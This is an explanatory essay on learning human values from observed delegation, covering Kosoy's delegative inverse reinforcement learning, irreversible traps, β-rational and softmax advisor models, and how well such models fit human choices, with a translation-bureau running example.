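# Learning Human Values from Observed Delegation

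## What it means to learn values from delegation

Learning values from delegation means inferring what a person wants by observing how decisions pass between that person and someone else. This is needed because people can rarely write down everything they care about, and an artificial system that follows an incomplete list exactly can still do harm. People also delegate decisions often, so there is plenty of evidence to learn from.

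For example, the owner of a small translation bureau might use an AI assistant for her correspondence. Most letters are routine, and the assistant answers them. Then an old client demands a refund for work that looks good. Refusing might lose the client, and paying might set a precedent the owner would hate. The assistant is uncertain which matters more to her, so it passes the letter back and observes what she does. She pays the refund, which settles the matter and gives the assistant some evidence that she will give up money to keep an old client.

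Now suppose that a new business partner is also watching. He never reads the letters and can draw conclusions only from how the owner sorts the pile each morning. She passes invoices and travel bookings to the assistant without reading them, and keeps everything from three particular clients for herself.

When the assistant passes the refund letter back, the assistant is the agent, meaning the system that acts without knowing the goal, and the owner is its advisor. The agent decides when to hand over, and it sees her choose between two actions, paying or refusing. When the partner watches the sorting, the owner is a principal, the assistant is her delegate and the partner is the observer. The principal decides when to hand over, and the observer sees her choose between two people. Her choice depends on both what she wants and what she expects the assistant to do. She may keep those three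 clients because they matter most to her, or because the assistant once offended one of them. Inference from a principal's choices therefore needs some account of her opinion of the delegate, unlike inference from an advisor's action.

Economists call the owner the "principal" and her assistant, the delegate, the "agent". Their usual example is an employer and an employee. The parallel is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an employee has desires of his own, whereas an artificial agent goes wrong because it lacks information that the principal has.

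Both directions of handover already occur in commercial software. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Experienced users moved from checking each action towards approving automatically, though they also interrupted more when something looked unusual. Anthropic was measuring autonomy rather than values, and asking a clarifying question is less like the refund case than handing back a whole decision is. Even so, both kinds of inference start from records like these.

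### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards. In each round, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. The environment is the rule that determines the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. A policy is the rule that determines the probability of each action the agent might take, given the history. A policy depends on the whole history because old events can matter; for example, a client who has already had two refunds may deserve a different letter.

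The reward function gives each history a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how good the situation is at that moment. Utility adds up these rewards over time. With no last round, the plain sum could be infinite, so later rewards get smaller weights, which is called discounting. A common choice gives a reward n rounds away the weight exp(−n/t), where t is the time scale. If t is 100, a reward 100 rounds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 300 rounds away for about 5%. An agent with a larger t gives distant rewards more weight.

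Regret is the expected utility that an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment and reward function. Nobody expects a learner to have zero regret, because that policy has the truth built in from the first round. Theorists instead want regret to be sublinear, which means that the total loss over T rounds grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. An agent with linear regret keeps losing a fixed share of the utility it could have had, however long it runs.

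Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a known reward function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the typical data as a log of decisions by competent people, such as workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, or expert pilots flying a helicopter. The log contains situations and actions but never rewards. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, calling it dynamic discrete choice. They attribute the noise in people's choices to private shocks, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a built-in preference for some randomness. Kang proves that the two models predict identical behaviour when their scales are suitably matched.

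### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

A trap is a situation that destroys long-run value and that the agent cannot leave. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two tiny worlds to show that ordinary learning fails when there are traps. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*. If it takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The second world is the same, but with *a* and *b* swapped.

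Any learning algorithm has seen nothing in the first round, so it takes *a* with the same probability p in both worlds. It falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so over T rounds the algorithm loses on average at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two worlds, which is linear regret. A better algorithm or more computing power would not help, because the only way to tell the worlds apart is to try an action that may lead into the trap.

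The problem is difficult because the agent cannot leave the second state. If it could, it could try each action once, lose only a round or two, and choose correctly from then on. Adding a third, harmless action that gives no reward doesn't help, because an agent that always takes it gets no reward in either world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version of the problem "Heaven or Hell" because an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

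Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by making assumptions. Some authors assume that the environment contains no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the agent after each one or take past errors as given, so that the agent only has to do well from its current state. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, since all actions are equally good from there on. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to meet these standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is not acceptable for surgery or an expensive spacecraft if the simulator leaves out physical details that matter.

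An agent can also start from a prior, which is a probability for each world it considers possible. The prior then determines how it acts. If the agent gives Kosoy's two worlds equal odds, it has no basis for choosing its first move. If it suspects that every untried action leads to a trap, it will never try anything new.

Learning what someone wants brings a further difficulty, even without traps. The agent in Kosoy's example sees its reward after acting, but the bureau's assistant does not. Two worlds could have identical environments but opposite reward functions. In one, the owner wants to keep old clients almost regardless of how much money she loses, and in the other she wants the money. The assistant's letters get the same replies in both worlds, so even ten thousand letters would not help it tell them apart.

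### What delegation supplies and what it costs

Delegation adds one action, written ⊥, to the agent's options. When the agent takes it, the advisor chooses the action for that round. Her choice affects the environment exactly as if the agent had made it, and the agent sees what she chose. In Kosoy's two worlds, the agent delegates in the first round, and an advisor who knows which action is fatal takes the other one. From that single observation the agent learns which world it is in, and it acts correctly from then on. Delegation also helps with the refund letter, where the owner's reply distinguishes between the two reward functions that ten thousand letters could not tell apart. Delegation thus gives the agent evidence about the goal and a safe way to avoid dangers it has no means of testing.

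Delegation depends on the advisor knowing things the agent doesn't. If she were as ignorant as the agent, she would only be guessing in its place. Kosoy treats the problem as one of transferring knowledge. For any task that a person can already do, the knowledge needed to avoid traps exists, and the question is how to get it into the algorithm. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally, which is why a procedure that includes a human looks attractive.

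The obvious drawback is the demand on the advisor's time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) treats asking for help as preferable to harmful behaviour but demanding of the supervisor's time and effort. Because the relative weight of harm and supervisor effort varies so much between people and applications, the paper leaves any penalty for asking out of the reward in its experiments and reports performance against the share of time steps in which the agent asks. This is a sensible way to present results, since a designer can then decide how much weight to give the advisor's time.

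Permanent delegation would be a poor policy even if the advisor's time were unlimited, because a safe advisor can still be mediocre. Kosoy considers an environment in which every action is safe, so even an advisor who acts at random never causes a disaster. If one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, this advisor gets a tenth of the available reward on average, and so does an agent that always delegates. To do better, the agent has to learn from the advisor's behaviour and then act for itself.

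Plaut and colleagues turn these considerations into two requirements. The agent's performance should approach that of the advisor (they say "mentor"), with average regret per step going to zero, and the rate at which the agent asks for help should also go to zero. They prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements in environments with irreversible errors and infinitely many states. Their main extra assumption is that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Kosoy's 2019 result requires a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. But her agent approaches the best possible policy even when the advisor often chooses badly, while Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the advisor's performance.

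The agent observes states, its own actions and the mentor's demonstrated actions, but no rewards. It can match the mentor without inferring what the mentor wants. That may be enough for good conduct, but it does not amount to finding the utility function.

### Where the idea comes from

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) traces the idea that a program might learn from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. The delegation setting descends directly from Jeffery Clouse's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), which later authors usually date to 1997. Clouse called the arrangement "ask for help". The learner asks a teacher what she would do in the current state, performs that action as though it had chosen the action itself, receives the reward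 and updates its policy as usual.

Clouse tried two rules for when the learner should ask. Under the first, it spreads its requests evenly over training. Under the second, it asks when its estimates for the best and worst available actions are close together, on the theory that it is then unsure. García and Fernández report that the second rule works poorly in mazes. Maze states are so well connected that the true values of the actions hardly differ, so the learner may keep asking long after it has learned the way. The rule measures how much the choice seems to matter rather than how much the learner still has to learn.

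Clouse's learner had a reward signal, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the case in which only the human knows the reward function. They begin with two problems with using plain inverse reinforcement learning to build useful machines. First, the robot should not adopt the reward function it infers. If it watches someone make coffee in the morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. They therefore give the robot the fixed goal of serving her reward function, whatever it turns out to be. Second, and more fundamentally, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if unobserved, but efficient performance can be a poor way to teach.

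Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game between a human and a robot. At the start the human learns the reward function and the robot does not. Both act in every round, see each other's actions, and receive the human's reward. In one of their examples, the human and robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

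Suppose θ is 0.52. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she is working efficiently, and that started by treating all values of θ as equally likely, concludes only that θ is above one half. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that efficient demonstration is in general not part of the best joint plan, and they tell designers to expect users to depart from it. The same problem can arise in delegation. An advisor who knows that the agent is watching may choose an action to teach it something, and an agent that treats the action as a plain preference will then be somewhat wrong about her values.

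Vanessa Kosoy's delegative inverse reinforcement learning (2017) combines the two lines of work. It keeps Clouse's request for help but removes the visible reward. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, the agent knows neither, and the advisor acts only in rounds the agent delegates. Kosoy regards this as a special case of the cooperative game, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the best pair of policies, with the human free to teach. Kosoy instead takes the advisor's behaviour as given, within limits on how often the advisor makes serious mistakes, and asks whether an agent that watches the advisor can make its regret approach zero as the time scale grows.

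## Writing the delegation problem down

Asking whether an agent's regret approaches zero requires definitions of a world, a goal and an advisor. Kosoy's 2017 essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts with the interface, which consists of a finite set of actions the agent can take and a finite set of observations it can receive. A tiny version of the translation bureau might have two actions, refund and refuse, and two observations, the client stays and the client leaves. A finite set can also be very large, such as the set of all possible letters of up to a thousand words.

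The history is empty before the first round. The probability of any longer history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation. If the assistant refunds with probability 0.5 and the client then stays with probability 0.9, the history "refund, stays" has probability 0.45. The next round adds two more factors, and both may depend on everything that happened in the first.

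The sets are finite to help guarantee that an optimal policy exists, because regret compares the agent with one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis about agents in arbitrary environments, explains that every environment has an optimal policy if the sets are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum.

### A reward that the agent never sees

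In most reinforcement learning theory, the agent receives a reward with each observation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* combines the two into a single "percept", so the agent knows after each round how well it has just done, and the thesis doesn't need to explain where the reward comes from.

Kosoy removes the reward from what the agent observes. The reward function, r, still scores every history that the environment can produce. An environment together with a reward function is a universe. The owner who wants to keep her clients and the owner who wants the money are in different universes with the same environment.

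Since r is a function of the history, it can only score what the history contains. Suppose the owner cares whether old clients speak well of her to their friends, but no observation shows whether they do. The designer then has to replace what she cares about with its expected value given the history.

Utility is a weighted average of the rewards:

U = [ Σ exp(−n/t) · r(history after n rounds) ] / [ Σ exp(−n/t) ]

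Both sums run from n = 0 to infinity. The denominator keeps utility between 0 and 1 for every time scale t. When t = 100, the denominator is about 100.5, so a single reward near the start makes up about 1% of the total.

Under this normalisation, the loss from a slow start becomes negligible as t grows. An agent that earns nothing for the first ten rounds and does everything right afterwards loses about 9.5% of its utility when t is 100, and about 0.1% when t is 10,000. But an agent that enters a trap in the first round loses nearly everything, however large t is.

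A designer can choose t by deciding how far ahead the agent should care. The first 3t rounds carry about 95% of the weight. If the assistant answers 20 letters on each of 250 working days a year, and the coming year should carry 95% of the weight, then 3t should be about 5,000 and t about 1,670. According to *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, more or less all the results carry over to discounts that aren't exponential, including one that counts the first t rounds equally and ignores the rest.

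The designer fixes the time scale t before the agent starts, and the policy may depend on it. An agent with a long future can spend more rounds learning. Kosoy therefore studies metapolicies, which are families with one policy for each time scale, and lets the advisor's behaviour vary with t in the same way.

### Adding the advisor

The essay adds the delegating action ⊥ to the interface and gives every observation an extra slot for the advisor's action. The slot contains ⊥ if the agent acted for itself. Each round of this extended history consists of the agent's action a, the advisor's action b and the ordinary observation o.

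The advisor has a policy too, written α. Kosoy requires it to be "autonomous", which means that the advisor never chooses ⊥, so she can't hand the decision back. If μ is the original environment, the extended environment assigns these probabilities after any given history:

| Agent's action a | Advisor's action b | Probability of observing b and o |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary action | ⊥ | μ(o after a) |
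| ⊥ | ordinary action | α(b) × μ(o after b) |
| ordinary action | ordinary action | 0 |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 |

In the top row, the agent acts and the world responds as usual. In the second row, the advisor picks an action and the world responds to that. The remaining rows rule out rounds in which both act or neither does.

For example, suppose the owner, when asked, refunds with probability 0.8. The client stays with probability 0.9 after a refund and 0.4 after a refusal. If the assistant delegates, it observes "refund, stays" with probability 0.72, "refund, leaves" with probability 0.08, "refuse, stays" with probability 0.08 and "refuse, leaves" with probability 0.12.

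μ and r take ordinary histories, and the extended history has too many entries, so Kosoy reduces it round by round. If the agent acted, she keeps its action and the observation. If it delegated, she replaces the ⊥ with the advisor's action. The reduced history contains every action taken but not who took it. For example, in a record of three letters, the assistant refunds and the client stays; the assistant delegates, the owner refuses and the client leaves; the assistant refunds and the client stays. The reduced history is "refund, stays; refuse, leaves; refund, stays".

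Both the environment and the reward function depend only on this reduced history, which commits the designer to two assumptions. First, the world responds to a decision in the same way whoever makes it. This rules out, for example, a client who would calm down on seeing the owner's own signature. Second, delegating reduces the agent's utility only when the advisor chooses worse than the agent could have. If the advisor's time is valuable, the designer can subtract a penalty for each delegation, and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the main theorem extends easily to this case.

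The advisor's policy, by contrast, takes the full extended history as input, so she may answer differently after the fiftieth request of the week than after the first. The formalism handles private information less well. The second row of the table multiplies α by μ, which assumes that the client's reply depends only on the history and the action. If the owner telephoned the client before deciding, her choice would also be evidence of how the client is likely to react, and the product would leave that evidence out. A designer who expects such calls has to include what the owner hears in the observations.

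### A hypothesis has three parts

The reward function r does not appear in the table, so no observation has a probability that depends directly on it, whether the agent acts or delegates. The agent can learn about r from a reply only because each of its hypotheses pairs a reward function with an account of how an advisor with that goal would behave. A complete hypothesis therefore consists of an environment, a reward function and an advisor policy.

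For example, an assistant might have two hypotheses that share the environment above. Under the first, the owner wants to keep her clients and refunds with probability 0.8. Under the second, she wants the money and refunds with probability 0.1. If the assistant pays a refund itself and the client stays, that outcome had probability 0.9 under both hypotheses, so the odds between them do not change. If it delegates and she pays, the odds shift by a factor of eight towards the first hypothesis. The client's reaction does not affect this factor, because the environment's contribution cancels.

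The conclusion is only as reliable as the advisor policies in the triples. Under a third hypothesis, the owner could want the money but give in to avoid quarrels, and so also refund with probability 0.8. No number of refund letters would distinguish this hypothesis from the first, so the inference needs an assumption that connects what the advisor does to what she wants.

Such an assumption also shortens the list. Ten environments, ten reward functions and ten advisor policies make a thousand triples, but a model of the advisor normally determines her policy from the environment and the reward function, which leaves a hundred. A designer who is unsure of the model can list the same universe several times, each time with a different advisor.

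Related frameworks have fewer unknowns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot full knowledge of how the world responds, so it is uncertain only about the reward parameter θ. The robot also doesn't need to guess the human's policy, because the researchers solve for a joint plan that includes it. In Kosoy's 2019 paper, the designer supplies the reward function, so the hypotheses are pairs of environment and advisor.

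Kosoy's 2017 theorem allows a countable list of triples, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and requires the true triple to be on it. Countability is hardly a restriction in principle, because the class of all computable environments is countable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a weak assumption that the true environment belongs to this class. But no real computer could work through the whole class, and a designer who cuts it to a manageable size may exclude the true environment.

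### Whole histories instead of states

Most of reinforcement learning relies on the Markov assumption. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the assumption that, given the current observation and action, the next observation and reward do not depend on anything earlier. An environment that satisfies it is called a Markov decision process, and its observations are called states. The assumption fails for the bureau if the only observation is the latest letter, because a client's reaction may depend on a quarrel two years ago.

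Kosoy's formalism does not make this assumption, so the environment, the reward function and both policies can all depend on the whole history. According to the essay, nearly all earlier research on asking for help was limited to Markov decision processes.

In one sense this generality is easy to achieve. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), another survey, points out that any problem becomes Markov if the entire history is treated as the state, though the resulting set of states may be far too large to use. With two actions and two observations, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 rounds.

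Even in a Markov environment, a learning agent would need more than the current state, because its next action depends on what it has learned from the past. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies in their game depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In Kosoy's setting, a belief about which triple is true is not enough on its own, because predicting what comes next under a given triple may require the whole history.

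The drawback is that the agent is never in the same situation twice, because every history is longer than the one before. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, observes that this rules out any algorithm that counts how often it has visited a situation and what followed. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis in the same tradition, adds that an optimal policy for one history may be useless for any other, and concludes that the general framework needs further structure before anyone can build much with it.

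So the agent can apply what it learns from one letter to the next only through its prior. Suppose the prior treats the owner's decision on each letter as a separate coin toss. Then seeing a thousand replies does not help the agent predict how she will handle letter 1,001. If instead every hypothesis in the prior describes one fixed attitude to refunds, each reply shifts the odds between attitudes and therefore changes the prediction for every later letter. The agent is back to something like counting, but only because the hypotheses treat different letters as instances of the same thing. If the designer leaves this connection out of the prior, more delegation cannot make up for it.

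The usual remedy is to map many histories to one state. For most Atari games, the last four frames are enough. Hutter's other examples are the board position in chess against an opponent who never changes strategy, and the running counts of results from a row of slot machines. He also proves that the states need not form a Markov process, as long as the solution of the original problem can still be written, approximately, in terms of those states.

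That is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a delegating agent on real records, but Hutter's agent receives rewards and has no advisor, so his theorem does not directly apply. Traps need particular care, because a map that merges a history in which the agent has entered a trap with one in which it hasn't will mix situations of very different value. The map must also keep whatever the advisor responds to, or her replies will look like noise.

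### The three-button example

Kosoy's replies to comments on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contain an example small enough to work out by hand. The agent has three actions, which can be pictured as a red, a green and a blue button. One of them is fatal: after the agent presses it, the reward is 0 in that round and in every later one. One is idle, giving a reward of 0 for the round and changing nothing else. The last is good, and gives a reward of 1 unless the agent has already pressed the fatal button. The agent does not know which is which, so it has six hypotheses:

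| Hypothesis | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fatal | idle | good |
| 2 | fatal | good | idle |
| 3 | idle | fatal | good |
| 4 | good | fatal | idle |
| 5 | idle | good | fatal |
| 6 | good | idle | fatal |

Kosoy does not specify what the agent observes. The example isolates the effect of delegation best if the buttons reveal nothing about their roles, so let the agent see the same blank screen after every press. All six hypotheses then share a single environment, the one that always returns a blank screen, and the roles sit entirely in the reward function. A history scores 1 if its last press was the good button and none of its presses was fatal, and otherwise 0. Even the trap needs no hidden machinery, because the history records the fatal press. (The score of the empty history affects no decision. Setting it to 1 gives the best policy a utility of exactly 1.)

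In the example, a state containing the last press and a list of the buttons pressed so far is enough to compute the reward under any of the six hypotheses. The last press alone is not enough, because "blue" and "red, blue" have different rewards if red is fatal and blue is good.

Suppose first that the agent cannot delegate and considers the six hypotheses equally likely. They stay equally likely forever, because a blank screen has probability 1 under each of them. The agent's best strategy is to choose a button and keep pressing it. The button is good in two of the six hypotheses, where the utility is 1, and in the other four the utility is close to 0. The average is about one third, however large t is. Switching buttons later doesn't help, because the second button gives high utility only if it is good and the first was idle. That is true in one of the six hypotheses, whereas staying with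 the first button gives high utility in two.

With ⊥ available, the screen shows which button the advisor pressed after a delegated round and stays blank after other rounds. Each hypothesis now needs an advisor policy that gives the probability of that press. If the advisor never presses the fatal button and the screen shows blue, hypotheses 5 and 6 are ruled out, and the agent can press blue safely. But blue is good in hypotheses 1 and 3 and idle in hypotheses 2 and 4, and the agent can't find out which by pressing it, since it sees no reward. It has to keep watching the advisor, and it can tell the good button from the idle one only if she presses the good one more often.

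## Choosing a model of the advisor

In the three-button example, the agent needs an advisor who presses the good button more often than the idle one and almost never presses the fatal one. A model of the advisor must quantify both conditions. Kosoy's 2017 essay does this with a single parameter, β, which links the probability of a mistake to how bad the mistake is.

### What a mistake costs

Let V be the best expected value that any policy can achieve from the current history onwards. Let Q(a) be the expected value if the next action is a and every later action is optimal. Both are weighted averages of rewards, like utility, except that the weights start afresh from the current round. If r is the reward for the history so far, then

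Q(a) = (1 − exp(−1/t)) · r + exp(−1/t) · (expected V after the next observation)

V is the largest of the Q values, so V − Q(a) is what the advisor loses by taking action a once and then acting perfectly. An advisor with policy α is strictly β-rational if, after every history and for every action a,

α(a) ≤ exp[β(Q(a) − V)] × (the probability of her likeliest action)

Suppose β is 100 and a refund is the best reply to a letter. If refusing loses 0.01 of value, the owner may refuse at most exp(−1), or 0.37, times as often as she refunds, so she refunds at least 73% of the time. If refusing loses 0.05, she refunds at least 99.3% of the time. (The word "strictly" means that nothing ever corrupts her judgement. Kosoy's full definition relaxes this.)

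### The likeliest action must be optimal

The inequality requires the advisor's most likely action to be exactly optimal after every history, however small β is. When a is that action, the same probability appears on both sides and cancels, leaving 1 ≤ exp[β(Q(a) − V)]. Since Q(a) can't exceed V, this holds only if the two are equal. An advisor with a β of 0.001 may choose badly almost as often as she chooses well, but her most frequent choice must still be optimal.

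The model allows random slips but not a systematic bias. The owner may misread a letter or refuse a refund because she is tired, provided that refunding is still her most common response whenever it is best. But if refusing is better by even one part in a million and she refunds 51% of the time, she is not β-rational for any β.

This part of the definition connects what the advisor does to what she wants. It excludes by assumption an owner who wants the money but usually gives in to avoid quarrels, because her most likely action is a mistake by her own standards. Each refund then counts as evidence that the owner wants to keep her clients. In return, the agent's task becomes much easier, because the agent only has to find out what the advisor does most often. Kosoy later described the method as essentially imitation learning plus denoising.

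### Softmax advisors

A softmax advisor takes each action with probability proportional to exp[βQ(a)]. Dividing the probability of any action by that of the best one gives exp[β(Q(a) − V)], which is the upper limit in the definition. She is therefore β-rational, and she makes every mistake as often as the definition permits. An advisor who never errs is also β-rational. The definition gives only upper limits, but the agent's hypotheses require probabilities, so a designer has to choose a particular rule.

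Softmax, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is the default in reinforcement learning. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from two main requirements on choice probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, and the better action must be more likely. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the product of the other two ratios, while the corresponding differences in value add up. Only exponential functions turn sums into products, which gives softmax. With two actions, any increasing function of the difference would do, so a record of refunds and refusals is not enough to identify softmax. Pitis offers the requirements as rules for how an artificial agent ought to choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

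The requirement about ratios fails when some actions are near-duplicates. In one of Pitis's examples, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, even though the eleven responses have only two distinct meanings.

Near-duplicate actions cause a different problem for β-rationality. Suppose refunding is the right decision and the owner does it 73% of the time, wording the letter in ten equally common ways. She always refuses in the same words. If each wording counts as a separate action, each refund letter has a probability of 7.3% and the refusal has 27%. Her most likely action is then a mistake, so she is not β-rational for any β, although her decisions are sensible. A designer should therefore define the actions as decisions, such as refunding or refusing, regardless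 of wording.

A value of β also means little until the designer fixes the scale of the rewards. As Pitis notes, halving every reward and doubling β leaves a softmax chooser's behaviour unchanged, so the designer can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices. This ambiguity does not affect which policy is best for the agent, because both versions of the reward function rank all policies in the same order.

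### Why β has to grow with the time scale

Kosoy's convergence theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3) as the time scale t increases. The exponent comes from balancing the losses from the agent's own mistakes against the losses from delegating. β has to grow because a wasted round loses only about 1/t of the value, while a trap can lose nearly all of it. If β stayed at 5, an advisor with a large t could press the idle button almost as often as the good one. She could also press the fatal button up to 0.7% (exp(−5)) as often as the good one, no matter how large t was.

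The table shows the limits in the three-button example when β = t^(3/4), which grows slightly faster than the theorem requires.

| Time scale t | β | Idle button, relative to good | Fatal button, relative to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | at most 0.73 | at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | at most 0.90 | at most 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | at most 0.97 | at most 10⁻¹³⁷³⁴ |

As t grows, this advisor may become more careless about single rounds but must become far more careful about traps. By the last row, an advisor who makes every decision herself is guaranteed only slightly more than half the available reward.

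Kosoy argues that this growth in β is a modest requirement. If the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and the advisor applies softmax to the next reward with a constant parameter c, then an action whose next reward is lower by δ is exp(−cδ) times as likely as the best action. The action affects only one round, so it lowers value by about δ/t. Matching exp(−cδ) to exp(−β · δ/t) gives β ≈ ct, which grows faster than t^(2/3). The advisor behaves the same way at every time scale, and β rises only because each mistake becomes a smaller share of the total.

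Laboratory data give a rough estimate of c. In a task from *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), people repeatedly chose between two buttons, one of which gave a reward about 75% of the time and the other about 25%. They began at chance and by the tenth trial chose the better button about 85% of the time. Odds of 85 to 15 for a difference of 0.5 in expected reward imply a c of about 3.5. This estimate probably understates how carefully they chose, since they were still learning which button was better.

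But the argument works only because such an environment has no traps. With the three buttons, an advisor who looks one round ahead can't tell the idle button from the fatal one, since both give a reward of 0 in the next round. If her c is 3.5, she presses the good button about 94% of the time and each of the others about 3% of the time. To avoid the trap, she has to apply softmax to the whole discounted sum of future rewards. β is again about ct, but she now loses about t units of reward by pressing the fatal button, instead of one, so she presses it at most exp(−ct) times as often as the good one. A designer who expects traps therefore needs an advisor who looks far ahead, and can't conclude that she does just because she chooses carefully for the next reward.

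### Whether a softmax advisor can enter the trap

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, objected in a comment on Kosoy's essay that softmax gives every action a positive probability, so an advisor who follows it may enter the trap herself. Kosoy agreed, but replied that the probability of this goes to zero as t grows. The advisor is more careful when more is at stake, as in the last column of the table.

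Regret can grow more slowly than linearly even if there is always some chance of a disaster that destroys a fixed share of all future value. A single fixed policy that enters a trap with probability p loses at least about pt over t rounds, so its regret is linear. But Kosoy's advisor and agent both follow metapolicies, so p depends on t and shrinks as t grows, and pt can grow more slowly than t. Rewards are also bounded, so no disaster is infinitely bad, and the agent can accept a small enough risk.

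The reply is mathematically sound, but it requires a lot of the advisor. People may slip at some minimum rate no matter how high the stakes are. Suppose the owner presses the wrong key one time in a thousand, whatever the key does. An agent that delegates 100 dangerous decisions to her then has a 9.5% chance of disaster. Kosoy's agent delegates more often as t grows, so the risk would rise instead of vanishing. A confirmation step for irreversible actions would help if slips at that step were independent of the first slip.

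There is little direct evidence that people take more care when the stakes rise. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) finds that paying people for their performance in a judgement task had a negligible effect on their behaviour. Such a payment is a much smaller incentive than the risk of losing a business or a patient, so the result doesn't refute Kosoy's assumption. But it suggests that a designer should measure how an advisor responds to high stakes before relying on her.

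### How well the model fits people

People choose quite consistently when the options are simple and involve no risk. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analysed two experiments in which people chose from 11 menus drawn from four options, or from 16 menus drawn from five. Most subjects made every choice in line with a single ranking of the options. Consistency is a weaker property than β-rationality, though, because someone who always takes the doughnut and always regrets it still has a consistent ranking.

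Noisy models can also do well on harder questions. In the judgement task of *Who is More Bayesian*, a logit model, which has the same form as softmax when there are two options, fits people's choices significantly better than another model with the same number of parameters. But a model could predict someone's behaviour accurately and still get their values wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

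They attribute such behaviour to systematic causes, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But he prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because the first is now worth $3.44 and the second $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

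In one of their scenarios, a diner walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The café is better by his own long-run preferences. But once he is outside the doughnut shop, his most likely action is to go in, which violates β-rationality for every β. More observations of him there would only raise the probability that a β-rational model assigns to the wrong answer.

Evans and colleagues then consider a diner who chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. Using a model without time inconsistency, they infer that he prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. With time inconsistency included, they infer a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. That is weak support, since the margin of error was 7 percentage points and the result is therefore consistent with an even split. The judges were also guessing about an imaginary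 person, so the experiment compares the model with human intuition rather than with anyone's actual preferences. The argument against β-rationality doesn't depend on this result, because it requires only a person whose most frequent choice is one he regrets.

A designer could give the agent a richer model of human error, but the agent would then have more explanations to choose from. Akgün and Gerasimou examined models in which people first shortlist the options, or never notice some of them. Together these models explain nearly all the subjects who don't fit a single ranking. But if someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available, those four choices fit 12 versions of the shortlisting model, 11 versions of one inattention model and 6 of another. These versions don't all imply the same preferences. The researchers conclude that achieving a perfect fit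 may make it harder to identify what the person prefers.

Bias can be hard to distinguish from good reasoning. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fits several models to people's repeated choices between uncertain options. People switch options less often than a simple unbiased learner would. Both a learner with confirmation bias and one that correctly updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule fit this pattern, so the data don't establish whether these people are making a systematic error.

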